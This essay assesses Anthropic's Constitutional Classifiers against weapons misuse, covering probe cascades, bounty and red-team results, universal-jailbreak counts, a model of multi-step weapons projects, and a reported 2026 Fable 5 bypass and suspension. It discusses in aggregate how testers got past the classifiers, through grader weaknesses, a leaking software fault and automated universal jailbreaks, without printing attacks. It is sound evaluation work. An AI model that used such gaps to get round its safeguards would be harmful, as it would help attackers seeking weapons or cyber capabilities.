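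A probe needs the guarded model's activations, so only someone who runs the model can use one. A company that builds a product on Claude through the API can add its own classifier but not its own probe. Each probe also works with only one particular model, so Anthropic has to train new probes for each release. Using probes therefore sacrifices some of the independence from the guarded model that Sharma and colleagues presented as an advantage in 2025.

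The saving in computing may also lead to more refusals for scientists, because the probe tends to flag harmless scientific requests. The cascade reduces this risk, since a flag only sends the request for a second check. But the probe also supplies 55% of the final score, so its bias can still affect the decision.

Anthropic wrote that the first-generation classifiers made its models "more expensive to use", but its list prices do not show an increase. Sonnet 4.5, which came with safeguards against biological weapons, cost the same per token as Sonnet 3.5, which had launched without them. Amodei wrote that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, which suggests that the company absorbed the cost, although prices might have fallen without the classifiers.

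Amodei's larger worry was that competition could push AI companies to drop their classifiers. Nothing requires a company to keep them, so a rival could save money by removing them, and others might feel pressure to follow. This worry is serious when classifiers add a quarter to the cost of every conversation. If they add only around 1%, a company would save very little by dropping them, and any developer can build probes for its own models.

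## How far the protection reaches and whether it survives determined attackers

Most of the published evidence that Constitutional Classifiers stop attackers comes from tests much narrower than Anthropic's current uses of them. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved 2025 system, which covered only chemical weapons, using ten preset questions, machine-generated attacks and a language model to grade the answers.

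### What the tests left out

The same classifiers could look strong or weak depending on which questions a team picks for the test. In the human test of the prototype, participants answered the hardest question in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues recommend picking questions that a real attacker would need answered. Their tests also used only a chatbot, so they did not cover models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own.

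Machine-generated attacks carry a different risk, because a classifier trained on synthetic text may learn to spot only synthetic attacks. The team guarded against this by testing on 5,681 prompts made with methods it had kept out of the training data. This was sensible, but the test was hard only for the input classifier. The output classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, perhaps because the unfamiliar attacks often damaged the model's answers and made them look suspicious. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues warned that a team relying only on synthetic tests can overfit to a limited set of cases, and that regular attacks by people remain essential.

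The grader compared each answer with a list of details that an unprotected model typically gives. An answer can match that list without containing instructions that work in a laboratory, and Sharma and colleagues admitted that their grader had trouble telling general knowledge from usable instructions. Malfunctions were a smaller problem, since Anthropic found that fixing them would have changed 0.26% of the grader's decisions in the public demonstration of February 2025.

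### New constitutions for new domains

The Constitutional Classifiers paper answers the charge of narrowness by saying that a new constitution extends the method to a new subject. Anthropic has since deployed classifiers that cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic tested them mainly on biology. They blocked everything in an internal trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of a virology test and 64.6% of a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not expect to block all of the public questions, because that set leaves out the most dangerous material.

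The second generation covers the same weapons, and Claude Fable 5 also has filters for cybersecurity. Anthropic calls these filters simply "safety classifiers", so they may be built differently from those in the papers.

Cybersecurity is a harder subject for this approach because a criminal and a hired security tester may ask for exactly the same code, whereas a request for a mustard gas recipe is visibly different from a request for a mustard recipe. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference in cybersecurity lies in who is doing the work and with what permission. For Fable 5, it chose to block such requests altogether until it has better ways of checking who is asking. A team can extend the method to a new subject quite easily, but a written rule about content cannot distinguish between identical requests from different people.

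The protection is much weaker outside the chosen subjects. Davies reported that jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects.

### The prototype and the public demonstration

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack the prototype, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although nine contained answers to more than six at that level. The team estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the advertised "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that interval.

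Sharma and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this test. The participants represented only some of the people who might attack a model. The programme paid them as soon as they reached half the detail, which gave them little reason to seek more. But the highest-scoring reports mostly relied on weaknesses in the grading, so the scores probably overstate how much dangerous information participants obtained.

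One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which had let participants see text the classifier had already flagged. The team didn't count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable for a study of classifiers. But an attacker would not care which part had failed, and Anthropic accepts in its 2025 safeguards report that such faults are legitimate vulnerabilities.

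For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions past its chemical-weapons classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

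The four winners each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and their average was 50. Active participants in the prototype test averaged about 26 hours. The systems were different, and some participants will have spent far longer than the average, but the prototype's clean record may be partly due to a shortage of time.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration had been easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the answer's instructions to find out. Anthropic had also left the classifiers unpatched all week, when in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

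Both points are fair for a novice working alone. The grader clearly helped, since participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question. But only the person who discovers a jailbreak needs that help, because others can copy the result. Those who copy it might still have work to do, since even participants who had solved seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Anthropic also cautioned that the classifiers it later deployed might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than the ones in the demonstration and tuned to refuse less.

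### Counting failures in the 2026 paper

Cunningham and colleagues compared their designs by counting "high-risk" findings, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The last column below adds 95% intervals, calculated by assuming that findings occur at random at a constant rate (a Poisson model).

| System | Queries tried | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
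|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The final system's rate is 3.7 times lower than the first generation's, but a single finding is weak evidence, and the intervals overlap for most of their length. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together, which had 8 findings in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. The newer designs as a group are probably more robust than the first generation, but the counts can't establish that the final system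 is better than the two before it.

Even this comparison is rough, because the team changed the rules partway through. For the last two systems it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes, which should have made attacks easier. It also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, so a few of those attacks may have gone unreported.

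The counts of universal jailbreaks make the first generation look weaker than the 2025 headline did. Participants found four attacks that got the rebuilt system to answer all eight questions at half detail, and each took 27 hours on average. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

The cascade also appeared to do well, since no participant's jailbreak drew answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system's clean record comes from the same bounty programme, which had missed those jailbreaks. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced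 an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Fifty steps and one jailbreak

How much one universal jailbreak matters depends on how the steps of a weapons project are related. In the 2025 paper's illustrative model, where the filters cut a novice's chance at each step from 0.95 to 0.77, the expected reduction over 50 steps is

(0.95 / 0.77)^50 ≈ 36,000.

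The paper's median of about 100,000 is higher because a few lucky projects get good answers at nearly every step. These projects account for most of the successes and raise the average.

Both figures assume that the attacker has a fresh 60% chance of a full answer at each step, independent of the others. That is a poor description of a universal jailbreak, which works on most of the questions. Suppose instead that the attacker has a 60% chance of holding a jailbreak that gives full answers at every step, and otherwise gets half the detail throughout. The chance of finishing is then

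0.6 × 0.95^50 + 0.4 × 0.5^50 ≈ 0.046,

compared with 0.077 for an unprotected model. The filters reduce the danger by a factor of only 1.7, although the average quality of the answers is exactly the same as before.

Far fewer than 60% of attackers would have such a jailbreak, but the same reasoning applies to lower figures. If one attacker in a hundred had one, the reduction would be at most about a hundredfold. The reduction then depends mostly on how many attackers can get a jailbreak that works at every step, and little on the number of steps. This supports the team's decision to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, but it also means the 100,000 figure applies only while nobody has one.

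Real jailbreaks lie in between, partly because they tend to make the model less capable. If a jailbreak worked at every step but lowered the novice's chance of success at each one from 0.95 to 0.90, the chance of finishing 50 steps would fall about 15-fold. Cunningham and colleagues measured this damage on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but two attacks reduced its score to 32.3% and 49%. The team found the gap between the two reduced scores worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

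### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A cyberattack may need far fewer than 50 steps, which helped turn a technical question about jailbreaks into a political one in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days it was disputing a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

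Anthropic called the reported bypass "narrow" and "non-universal" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. It objected that applying the directive's standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases.

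Officials took the report more seriously. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly bypassed the safeguards. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model, the Commerce Department restricted it with export controls. The US had never used export controls on an AI model in this way.

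The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account of the bypass than the first statement did. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If the company's own tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not already get.

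Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
- prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, with the fixes made available for testing;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

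Anthropic presented these as part of its wider cooperation with the government, so it is unclear whether any of them was a condition of lifting the controls.

### What should count as failure

The case for demanding more than resistance to universal jailbreaks is strongest where a single answer can do the damage. Anthropic concedes in its 2025 safeguards report that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. Its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published after Fable 5 returned, uses four factors: how broadly the jailbreak works, how much new capability an attacker gains, how easily the attacker can use that capability, and how easily others can discover the technique. Anthropic can also raise a rating because of one sufficiently dangerous output, so a jailbreak may count as serious even if it is narrow or unreliable.

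CNAS proposes a similar list, but adds whether a jailbreak works only on a single question or also in long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Fable 5 looks less secure on this measure. CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer autonomous work within days. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model, but that claim can be true even if the model has fairly serious failures.

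Some people in Washington may have wanted a much stricter standard. According to a news report that Willison quoted in June, one option was to ensure that Anthropic's models could not be jailbroken, though this may be impossible. If that were a condition for release, no model that Davies's team had tested by late 2025 would qualify, because the team had broken all of them.

Anthropic expects some attacks to get past the classifiers, so it relies on other layers of defence to catch them. Slower, more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks in past conversations, outside firms watch criminal forums, and bounties encourage people to report what they find. For Fable 5, Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it admits hurts its relations with customers.

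Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it can often respond quickly. In one test, it divided about 16,000 of the prototype testers' prompts by date and retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier ones. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, although deployment could take days. But the later prompts came from the same programme and probably resembled the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against a new kind of attack.

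The 2025 safeguards report estimates that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. These gaps in availability could seriously hinder someone who needs weeks of guidance on a weapon, but someone who needs one afternoon's help with a cyberattack could wait for a day when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic seems to have been right that the Amazon bypass was minor, but its general argument for layered defence is much more convincing for biological weapons than for hacking.

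Closing every narrow gap would also bring back refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic says the classifier it trained to stop the reported bypass flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In the rapid-patching test, false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.
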